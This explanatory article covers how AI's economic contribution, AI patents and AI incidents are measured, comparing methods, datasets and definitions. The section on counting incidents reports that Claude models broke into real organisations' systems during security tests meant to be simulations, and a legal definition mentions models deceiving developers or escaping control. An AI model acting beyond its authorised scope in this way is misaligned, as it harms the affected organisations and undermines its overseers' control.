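Estimates of AI's share of US economic growth in 2025 range from almost all to almost none. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, though such investment was only 4% of GDP. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about two-fifths of growth over the first three quarters. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, described AI's contribution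 for the year as "basically zero".

Much of the difference between Furman's and Hatzius's estimates comes from how they treat imports. GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because the spending totals include foreign goods. If a company building a data centre spends $3 billion on American construction and $7 billion on equipment, of which $6 billion is imported, investment rises by $10 billion, imports by $6 billion and GDP by $4 billion. Furman's percentage does not deduct imports. Hatzius deducts them, and since most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, he argues that much of the spending adds to those countries' GDP.

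Deducting imports correctly is difficult. Trade statistics don't separate AI computers from other computers, so an analyst who deducts all computer imports from AI spending removes too much. Importers stocked up in early 2025 to get ahead of tariffs, and some of those goods had nothing to do with data centres. Much of the price of an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan also pays for design work done in California, which belongs in American GDP even though the chip is imported.

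The choice of period also matters, because a contributor's share of growth depends on how fast the rest of the economy grew. A contribution of one percentage point is 80% of growth when the economy grows by 1.25%, and 40% when it grows by 2.5%. Growth was weak in the first half of 2025, which raised the share of any steady contributor. Furman cautioned that the economy would still have grown without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have invested more.

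The 92% figure therefore describes fairly well how concentrated the growth in spending was, but it is a poor estimate of how much of US growth AI caused. Subtracting imports gives a better estimate. AI's contribution is unlikely to be exactly zero while American builders and electricians are putting up more data centres each year, but it could be a small fraction of the headline investment figures.

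### Planned repairs

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the new international standard for national accounts, makes AI a distinct type of software, as the Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz explain. It also treats data as an asset. Countries that follow it will eventually publish a figure for AI software, but they still have to agree on how to estimate it. The OECD says there is no standard definition yet of AI investment as a separate asset. Chips and buildings will stay in their existing categories. Statisticians will also have to decide whether an accounting program with an added chatbot counts as AI software.

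The US Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which combines several older yearly business surveys, is due to ask companies about their AI expenses. It would record dollar amounts, whereas the BTOS records only a yes or no, so a firm that spends $200 a year would no longer count as much as one that spends $200 million. The answers will still depend on what an accountant recognises as AI, and they will probably leave out AI included in other software at no extra charge, as Ramp's index does.

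Economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a more ambitious plan in the Brookings article. In the near term, they want an index of how intensively businesses use generative AI. AI providers already record how many tokens (small pieces of text a model reads and writes) each customer uses. The providers would convert these records into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without identifying customers. Later, the national accounts would show AI-related chips, data centres and cloud services separately, and record AI services as an input that industries buy. "Satellite" accounts, kept alongside GDP, would cover things GDP misses, such as time AI saves in the home.

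Like Ramp's payment data, the index would not depend on what survey respondents understand by AI. But a newer model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving the same answer an older one gave in fifty tokens, so the index could rise even if people asked no more questions. It would also miss companies that run openly available models on their own computers, unless those companies also reported their use. The proposed capital category covers infrastructure "driven by AI development", so somebody would have to judge what each data centre is for.

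## How much does the number of AI patents depend on the method?

The estimate of European AI investment in the previous section multiplies some kinds of spending by AI's share of patents (OECD, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That share depends heavily on the counting method. In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2024), Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues applied four established methods to the same US patents and found that AI's share of those granted in 2019 ranged from 3% to 17%.

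### How a patent comes to count as AI

Patents describe inventions publicly and in detail, and the records go back decades, so they are an obvious way to track a technology. But they carry no official AI label, so researchers decide afterwards which ones count as AI, using documents that applicants and examiners wrote for other purposes.

Suppose a company patents a scanner that uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tumours. Examiners give every patent one or more codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a hierarchical system that the European and US patent offices developed for sorting patents by technology. The scanner will get a code for medical imaging and perhaps one for neural networks. A researcher who counts AI patents by code will find it only if it has the neural network code.

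A keyword search finds the scanner's patent if the text contains a phrase on the researcher's list, such as "neural network", and misses it if the company's lawyers wrote "trained image model" instead. Another method counts patents that cite AI research papers, but citation habits differ between industries. The last method uses a classifier, a program that has learned from examples of AI and non-AI patents, to judge which group the scanner's patent resembles.

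Researchers also have to choose which documents to count. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index reported 62,264 AI patents granted in 2022 and another 128,952 filings that patent offices had not granted, so a count of all filings would have been about three times as high. Companies often patent one invention in several countries, and the UN's patent agency, WIPO, groups those documents into a "family" that it counts once.

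### Four methods, the same patents

Hötte and colleagues used four methods to identify AI patents among those the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted between 1990 and 2019. The keyword method uses an earlier study's list of terms for neural networks, robotics and language processing. The citation method collects patents that cite AI research. WIPO's method combines keywords with codes for computing. The USPTO's method is a classifier that includes many inventions that merely apply AI.

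| | Keywords | Citations | WIPO | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, 1990–2019 | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 2000–2009 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Share from US applicants | 62% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| Share with public research support, 2010–2017 | 33% | 52% | 28% | 22% |
| Four largest firms' share of company patents | 11.7% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 17.7% |

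Together the methods identified about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%, were in all four sets. That percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4%. Still, fewer than one in five keyword patents were in all three other sets.

The four sets add up to about 986,000 entries for 732,000 patents, so at least 65% of the patents were in only one set. The USPTO's set is missing about 137,000 patents that at least one other method counted as AI.

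Some conclusions hold for every method. All four sets grew over the three decades, with a dip in the early 2000s, and AI patents grew faster than patents in general. IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five firms in every set. All four sets also show signs of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did. These signs are strongest in the keyword set and weakest in the USPTO's.

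The four largest firms hold between 12% and 18% of company patents, a large share for four firms but far from control of the field. Hötte and colleagues found no sign in any set of patents that concentration had risen since 1990. Their data also don't measure who controls the computers and data that AI depends on.

Other conclusions change with the method. The estimated size of the field varies elevenfold. AI patenting accelerated in the 2010s according to the keyword and WIPO counts, but slowed down according to the other two, including the citation count. The share of AI patents that had public research support ranges from about a fifth to a half, which matters for debates about whether governments should fund AI research.

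The rankings of firms below the top few also change with the method. Fanuc, which makes industrial robots, and Honda are in the top ten only on the keyword list, probably because "robot" is one of the keywords. Apple is fourth by citations and absent from the other three lists, while Samsung is in the top five of every list except the citation one. Hötte and colleagues point out that investors and banks may use such rankings when deciding whom to fund.

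The same method can give different totals when researchers apply it differently. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) followed WIPO's method but searched for the key phrases only in patent titles. It found 132,000 US patents for 1976 to 2019, fewer than the 159,000 that Hötte and colleagues found for a period 14 years shorter.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

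The highest figure in the comparison, 17%, comes from the USPTO's classifier. Oblon's *Using AI To Track AI Patents At The USPTO* (2020), a law firm's account, describes how the office built it. The classifier used eight neural networks, each trained to detect one kind of AI, such as speech, computer vision or machine learning. To train the machine learning network, the office started with 959 patents known to be about machine learning. It then followed citations to and from them to find about 470,000 possibly related documents, and picked 15,000 counterexamples from outside that group. The training data therefore contained clear positive and negative examples but few borderline ones.

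A patent counted as AI if any of the eight networks flagged it, so their false positives accumulate. If each network wrongly flagged 1% of non-AI patents, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag nearly 8%. If 10% of all patents were truly AI, these errors would add about 7 percentage points to the measured share.

The USPTO announced "superior performance compared to existing alternatives" when it released its dataset of 13.2 million patents and published applications. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) puts the precision of the office's classifier at 40.5% and its recall at 37.5%, based on the office's own reported values. By the formula in the first section, a classifier with those scores finds 375 of every 1,000 true AI patents and adds 551 false ones. The total of 926 would be only 7% too low, even though most of the patents in it didn't belong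 there. Such a dataset could give a reasonable national total but a badly wrong list of leading firms.

These scores may understate how well the classifier identifies AI patents. They combine results for the eight kinds of AI, so a speech patent that the classifier filed under language processing probably counts as an error, even though it is an AI patent.

The USPTO has since revised its method. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer language model and extra training examples from close to the classifier's "decision boundary", where its classifications are least certain. People have to label those examples. In *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024), which uses a similar procedure, students each judged about 100 patents that a program had picked because their classification was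 most uncertain. After every ten answers, the program retrained and chose new patents. This trains a classifier efficiently, but it means that students make the hardest decisions about what counts as AI in a few dozen hours of work.

Newer classifiers score far higher. The one in *AI Patents in the United States and China* has a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. It is weaker on evolutionary computation, where programs improve by a process like natural selection, because it had only 128 training examples in that category. *DeepInnovation AI* (Gong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 97.4% for a worldwide dataset of 2.4 million AI patents. It gives keyword methods an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.59.

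Scores like these measure agreement with a particular set of labels. Gong and colleagues trained their final classifier on a million patents, and the half-million AI examples were patents that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had labelled as AI with high confidence. GPT-4 labelled each patent "True" or "False" from its title and abstract, using a prompt that named machine learning, neural networks, language processing and computer vision as examples of AI. The classifier's definition of AI is therefore roughly that prompt, as GPT-4 applied it. The researchers also checked the results against patents labelled by hand, which is a better test, but the people who labelled them needed a definition too. Two classifiers could each score 97% on their own test patents and still produce very different totals.

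*Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, a paper from the University of Maryland, tests the widely used methods against one another and reports "substantial performance limitations". It proposes correcting the labels used to train classifiers. Researchers usually have some patents they know to be AI and many that nobody has checked. Some of the unchecked patents are AI, so a classifier trained to treat them all as non-AI learns to reject patents it should accept. The Maryland method draws on "positive-unlabelled" learning, which treats unchecked examples as unknown, and uses CPC codes to work out which labels need correcting.

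### What happens when a new term arrives

Even an accurate method goes out of date as inventors adopt new words. Few people wrote "large language model" before about 2020, although companies had been patenting text-prediction programs for years. A researcher who adds the phrase to a keyword list and searches every year again will therefore find many recent patents and almost no early ones.

Suppose inventors obtained 100 patents on language modelling in 2015 and 300 in 2024. A search for the older terms "neural network" and "machine learning" finds 80 of the 2015 patents. By 2024 many applicants mention only "large language model", so the same search finds just 100 of the 300.

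| | 2015 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 200% |
| Old keyword list | 80 | 100 | 25% |
| List with "large language model" added | 80 | 280 | 250% |

In this example, keeping the old list hides most of the growth, and updating it exaggerates the growth. The updated list is closer to the truth, but its recall has risen from 80% to 93%, and the extra patents it finds as a result can be mistaken for new inventions.

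Including or leaving out one common search term can greatly change the number of AI patents counted. Hötte and colleagues found that four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) were enough to find most of the patents matched by a list of more than forty terms. "Robot" can also inflate the count, because it will match patents on robots that use no AI.

Applicants may also simply be using more AI vocabulary than they once did. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a UK government analysis, found that the average number of AI-related technologies named per patent rose from about 2 in 2014 to over 3.5 in 2023. It interprets this as a sign that inventions combine more kinds of knowledge, which may be right, but a patent with more AI terms is also easier to find. A search list containing a random half of the terms in use would catch about 75% of patents with two terms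 and 94% of those with four.

When the patent offices add a code to the CPC, they normally reclassify older patents that belong under it, so the code can cover inventions from before it existed. This makes codes better suited than keywords to comparisons over long periods. But reclassification can take years, and until it is finished, recent patents are more likely than old ones to have the new code. Counts made during that time overstate growth, and later counts will show more patents in the early years.

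The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines CPC groups with a keyword list that analysts can easily update to keep up with these changes. The OECD developed this method partly because of the surge in generative AI. Software suggests additional terms, experts check them, and an annex compares the results with those of the OECD's previous method. Such parallel runs are valuable, but most revised AI statistics lack them. The comparison would need repeating with every update, since each new batch of terms favours recent patents, as in the example above.

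Sometimes the category changes. *Worldwide utility patents in AI granted to inventors* (2024), a chart from the US government's science statistics centre, NCSES, uses patent codes to count patents in "AI". The equivalent NCSES chart in 2026 is *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances*. The longer name matches an item in a list of key technologies that Congress wrote into law in 2022. "Autonomy and related advances" could include drones and self-steering vehicles that the earlier category left out, so readers should check which codes each chart uses before joining the two.

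### Why the AI Index found 32,000 more patents

Between its 2024 and 2025 editions, the AI Index changed how it counts patents. The 2024 edition used data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI made its own selection from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. It built a keyword dictionary with the help of AI models, added published lists and synonyms, and searched titles and abstracts, machine-translating the text where necessary. A patent qualified if it matched a keyword or had an AI-related code.

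The table shows patents granted worldwide. The rounded figures follow from the growth rates that each edition gives for its latest year.

| Year of grant | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,999 | 3,833 | 3,866 |
| 2022 | 62,264 | about 94,500 | |
| 2023 | | 122,511 | about 121,200 |
| 2024 | | | 131,121 |

The 2010 figure for the 2024 edition comes from a chart that reproduces its data, Voronoi's *China is Winning the AI Patent Race*.

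The count for 2022 rose by about 52% from one edition to the next. The database and the selection rule changed at the same time, so the published figures can't show how much each contributed. The 2025 edition counts each patent family only once, but that doesn't explain the increase because it can only lower a total.

AI patents rose 29.6% in the latest year of data in the 2025 edition, but comparing that edition's latest figure (122,511) with the 2024 edition's (62,264) would suggest that they nearly doubled in a year. The editions also differ on long-run growth. Between 2010 and 2022, AI patents multiplied by 31 according to the 2024 edition and by about 25 according to the 2025 edition.

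The two editions also show different histories of national leadership. In the 2024 edition, the United States accounted for 54.1% of AI patents in 2010. In the 2025 edition, its share peaked at 42.8% in 2015. In both editions, China now has by far the most, with 61.1% of grants in 2022 in the 2024 edition and 69.7% in 2023 in the 2025 edition. However, the 2025 edition assigns a patent to the country whose office first granted it, so a Japanese company's patent may count as American if the US office granted it first.

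Stanford HAI's latest edition reports growth of only 8.2% in 2024, which suggests a sharp slowdown. Patents are added to databases with a delay, so that figure could still rise. But the 2023 total fell by about 1% from one edition to the next, so there is no strong reason to expect a large upward revision.

### The same problem with research papers

Stanford HAI's count of research papers had a similar break in the same year, which hid almost all of a year's growth. The 2024 edition reported 242,290 AI publications in English and Chinese for 2022, using CSET's data. The 2025 edition reported 242,740 for 2023, but it had switched to OpenAlex, an open database of research, and a program called the CSO Classifier, and it counted only English-language papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. Within the new series, publications grew by 19.7% in 2023, which implies about 202,800 for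 2022, 16% fewer than the 2024 edition reported.

Stanford HAI disclosed the new database and classifier but described the resulting differences as slight. It also warned that the new count might miss papers that use AI in fields such as social science. The classifier matches papers against a catalogue of research topics, and the version used for the 2025 edition included more than 150 new AI topics. Like new patent keywords, these topics match recent papers better than old ones.

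The 2026 edition's total is consistent with the 2025 edition's, but its national shares are not. China's share of publications appears to fall from 23.2% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2024. Over the same year, the share of papers with no known country rose from 21% to 39%, probably because of missing data about authors. Among papers with a known country, China's share was about 29% in both years.

### Is there a correct number?

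Hötte and colleagues recommend that researchers and officials use several methods before drawing conclusions, and choose the one that suits their question. A narrow keyword set suits someone studying the technology at the centre of the current boom, while a broad classifier suits someone asking how far AI has spread into other products. D'Alessandro (2025), in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, traces the ambiguity to AI's broad applicability. The tumour scanner, for example, is both a medical invention and an AI invention, so improving the classifier will not settle which of the two it is.

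The OECD report *What technologies are at the core of AI?* (2023) counts AI patents at two levels. It uses keywords and classification codes to identify a broad set of US patents from 2000 to 2018, then uses citations to select a smaller group of "core" AI patents. Readers can see whether a trend appears in both sets or only among patents outside the core.

This is a good argument against a single official total, but it doesn't justify every difference between counts. Some of the gaps that Hötte and colleagues found come from deliberate choices, such as whether to include inventions that merely apply AI. Others come from mistakes, such as when the USPTO's classifier flags a patent that has nothing to do with AI. Overlap figures can't distinguish the two, because a broad method and an inaccurate one both include patents that the others leave out. To tell them apart, people have to check a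 sample of patents from each set against that set's own definition.

Publishing several counts also lets users pick the most convenient one. A minister who wants to show that a country is keeping up in AI will prefer 17% to 3%. The choice of count affects the OECD's investment estimates too. If patent counts for a European country varied as much as the American ones, its estimate for company training, branding and design would be more than five times as high with the broadest count as with the narrowest. Giving both ends of that range would be more honest than choosing one, but a range that wide may be of little use for setting a budget.

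## What has to happen for something to be counted as an AI incident?

Patent offices keep a complete record of the patents they grant, so researchers only have to decide which ones are about AI. There is no complete record of the harm that AI does, so people who count AI incidents have to search for them, mostly in the news, and then decide whether each story describes one.

Two public databases supply most of the figures. The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in November 2020, relies on human editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects news stories automatically. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents from AIID for all of 2025 and 435 from AIM for January 2026.

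### Five definitions

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. They record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A near harm is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For example, editors can record a robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record the event if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

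The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, after experts had discussed them for more than 18 months. An incident requires actual harm, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The case of the robot that a worker stopped in time is therefore an incident for AIID and a hazard for the OECD. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that each jurisdiction may decide which incidents and hazards to deal with.

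Lawmakers have set narrower definitions, because a company that fails to report can face penalties.

| Definition | What qualifies | Who reports or records it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Editors, from public sources |
| OECD incident | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Software, from news stories |
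| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to such harm | Software, from news stories |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Companies responsible for high-risk systems or for the most powerful general-purpose models |
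| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53) | Catastrophic harm, injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Developers of the most advanced models |

The EU's reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The duty for high-risk systems was due to follow in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other rules for those systems on which it depends. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a similar law in New York follows in 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They also note that EU authorities need not combine or publish the reports they receive,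 and that companies in California and New York need not make theirs public. These laws may eventually give regulators better information without producing a public count.

Legal definitions also depend on judging how serious the harm was, and experts disagree about that. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of ten AIID incidents from the same reports. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise score, but two officials applying the word "serious" to the same reports could well count different numbers of incidents.

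### Was AI involved enough?

AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data because of ordinary access controls. The database excludes this case because AI was the programme's purpose but didn't cause the leak. Citations invented by a chatbot count as an incident if a lawyer files a brief containing them, but not if the lawyer catches them before filing. A chatbot outage doesn't count even if thousands of people complain, unless it has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care.

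The test can be impossible to apply because sometimes nobody can find out what would have happened without the AI, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably an example. The authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it would be hard to establish which families they would have accused without it.

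The OECD's test is looser. It counts harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly", through a system's development as well as its use. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a lawsuit in which a Dutch data company accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on the company's product database without permission. The lawsuit fits the OECD's definition, which includes breaches of intellectual property law. It would probably not qualify for AIID, whose editors don't treat collecting data to train AI as an incident in itself.

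### One event or many?

In 2022, AIID's editors had a backlog of reports about AI risks that described no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) created a separate category for them, called "issues". An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. One example is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image recognition software. If somebody altered a real sign and a car crashed as a result, that would be an incident.

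They also introduced the "variant", an incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as one already in the database. Suppose facial recognition software at a checkpoint misidentifies 200 people. Editors could write 200 records, which would overwhelm them, or record one incident and 199 variants. With variants, the incident count would be 1. If journalists had reported the same 200 errors at four checkpoints with different software, the count would probably be 4, although the number of people harmed would be the same.

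Editors can also give two events separate records if they judge them distinct enough. Atherton and McGregor's latest rules, dated October 2026, allow this for a campaign and one of its parts. An influence operation that spreads 500 fake videos might count as one incident, or as two if one of the videos had its own victim and consequences.

AIID's editors attach later articles and lawsuits about an event to its original record. AIM's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A fatal crash in March, a lawsuit in June and a verdict the following year could become three entries in AIM but would be one in AIID.

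### How the two databases find incidents

Anyone can submit a report to AIID, and editors then check it, look for an existing record of the same event and write a short summary. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors. One of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when nothing new came up or when they ran out of time.

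The editors' interests may also affect what enters the database. Seven of its incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. Richards and colleagues suggest that the cluster of police cases may exist partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. Nearly all the sources are in English.

AIM uses software to identify incidents instead of having editors read submissions. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on events tagged with AI topics. One language model removes events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies the individual articles and, if their labels don't match the event's, gives the event the label that most of them have. Finally, it compares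 each new event with similar ones already in AIM and merges any that seem to be the same.

AIM recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, about eleven times AIID's monthly average for 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to AIM's automated, multilingual collection and AIID's slower manual review. The two databases also treat general articles differently. AIID classifies a report as an issue rather than an incident if it describes a trend without identifiable events. The OECD's software, however, recorded a general article about criminals using AI for phishing and deepfakes as a single incident, *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026). A similar OECD entry, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), covers an article reporting that the number of deepfakes had grown by nearly 900%.

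Mengesha and colleagues tested how much duplicates and general articles affect a count. They searched both databases for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Separate individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 |

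AIM's raw entries grew almost tenfold and AIID's sixfold, but the number of separate cases tripled in both. AIID had a sixth as many entries as AIM but twice as many separate cases. Although the numbers are small and the researchers filtered the two databases differently, these results are a reason not to assume that AIM's larger total represents more distinct events.

Combining the databases doesn't remove the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIID, AIM and a third collection. It warns that databases may record related events separately and that its counts are of reported incidents, not distinct failures.

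### Four break-ins under each definition

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

| Definition | Likely count | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | 1 to 4 | Whether editors treat the later cases as variants |
| OECD incident | 0 to 4 | Whether a break-in is in itself harm to property or a breach of protected rights |
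| OECD hazard | 0 to 4 | Any case that isn't an incident probably belongs here |
| Serious incident (EU) | Probably 0 | Whether anyone suffered serious harm |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Probably 0 | Whether anyone was injured or the harm was catastrophic |

AIID normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, but these failures did not. Under Atherton and McGregor's security rules, actual unauthorised access is enough to count as an incident. The number of incidents then depends on whether the cases involved the same system and had similar causes. If different Claude models were involved, editors would have a good reason to keep four separate records.

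AIM's actual count could be higher than four, since it bases its entries on news coverage. Anthropic made its disclosures over about six weeks, and a follow-up article published more than four days after the first could be counted as another entry. A reader might therefore find no incidents in official reports of serious incidents and half a dozen in AIM, even though both had applied their rules correctly.

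### How revision changes the growth rate

The 2025 AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, which implies 149 for 2023. The 2024 edition had reported 123 for 2023, so Stanford HAI's figure for that year rose by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions.

| Edition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 | | |
| 2025 | 149 | 233 | |
| 2026 | | 233 | 362 |

The increase most likely comes from editors continuing to find older events. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for February and March 2025 describes almost a hundred additions, including incidents that the editors had missed. The winter *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes a later batch that included an incident from 2020. The newest year is always the least complete, so comparing it with an older, revised year understates growth.

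Comparing first-published figures avoids this problem if editors take about as long to catch up each year. On that basis, recorded incidents grew by 89% in 2024, from 123 to 233, rather than by 56%. The 2026 edition gives the same 233 for 2024 as the previous edition, which suggests that Stanford HAI did not revise it. If so, the 55% rise to 362 the following year already compares first-published figures. Growth therefore slowed from 89% to 55% on a comparable basis, although the headline rates of 56% and 55% make it look steady.

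Stanford HAI says it prefers AIID to AIM partly because AIID's records are stable, but the 21% revision shows that AIID's yearly totals are not. Stanford HAI warns in the 2026 edition that past figures may change. Users of the database also report different counts for the same year. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 AIID incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI, possibly because the two downloaded the data at different times.

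The AI Index figures also have an older break, because the 2023 edition used a different collection, AIAAIC. That edition reported 260 incidents and controversies for 2021, while Stanford HAI's current AIID series has fewer than 100 for that year. A reader who took the 2021 figure from that edition and the 2023 figure from the next would conclude that incidents had halved. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) now uses the AIID figures, although its title still refers to controversies.

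### Why the count has risen

The number of recorded incidents can be written as

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded × entries per event

Most people reading a rising chart want to know whether harmful events per use have increased, but a change in any of the four terms can produce the same line. AIID's first-published count grew by 55% in 2025. Assuming recording stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if use doubled and rose by about 30% if use grew by 20%.

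There is good evidence that AI use has grown. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become safer. The paper's authors suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine.

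The effect of press coverage is harder to measure. Wider interest in AI leads journalists to report more incidents, but they may lose interest in a type of harm once it is common. According to the OECD's website, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share falls whenever total AI coverage grows faster than coverage of incidents, so it can't show whether harm itself has grown.

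The databases and the press can also reinforce each other. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such articles can prompt more people to look for deepfake scams and submit them to the databases.

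Deepfakes make up much of the recent total. By Cybernews's count, 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025 involved fake audio, images or video, and 132 involved fraud. There is little evidence that AIID widened its criteria to include them. The definition has hardly changed since 2022, and using the variant category should lower the count. The rule allowing separate records for a campaign and one of its parts appeared in the published guide only in October 2026, too late to affect the 2025 figures unless editors were already following it.

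Criteria can drift even when the definition stays the same. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. Researchers could measure this drift by giving today's editors a sample of submissions from 2021 and counting how many they would now accept, but there seems to be no published test of this kind. AIM has a clearer break, because in November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine learning method with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier incidents to match. Comparisons across that date are reliable only once the relabelling is complete.

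Changes in editing affect AIID's record numbers. Atherton's roundups total about 450 new records from February 2025 to January 2026, while Stanford HAI dated 362 incidents to 2025, so probably at least a fifth of the additions concerned other years. Editors added 108 records in the three months to January 2026 and 148 from May to July, according to Atherton's summer roundup (2026). The 37% increase could reflect more incidents, more submissions or more hours of editing.

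### What a rate per use would need

An incident rate divides the number of harmful events by a measure of how often they could have happened, and both must cover the same systems, people and period. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the question must include this measure of exposure from the start, because a system with more users will produce more failures even if it is no less reliable. Dividing AIID's total by the number of ChatGPT users would be meaningless, since the total includes car crashes and wrongful arrests.

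Mengesha and colleagues propose writing each question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity, R the risk event and T the timeframe. In their self-harm example, they wanted to know in how many conversations chatbots gave a harmful or inadequate response to US users seeking support about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) and how often its models responded well in difficult test cases. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots.

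They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though their number rose by two-thirds. Matching entries in AIID had risen sixfold.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so applying the result to every conversation probably makes both percentages too high. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, the researchers put the chance that use was rising while harm per use fell at only 59%. Still, the exercise shows that the incident count can rise while the rate of harm falls.

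*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed records of their own systems' failures, while public databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted.

### Crash reports

Automated vehicles are the best test of the news-based method because the law requires companies to report crashes. In California, companies testing these vehicles on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's incidents involving automated vehicles from 2019 to early 2025. AIID had between zero and four a month, while California had up to 22. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, or 0.199 after allowing for delays in the news.

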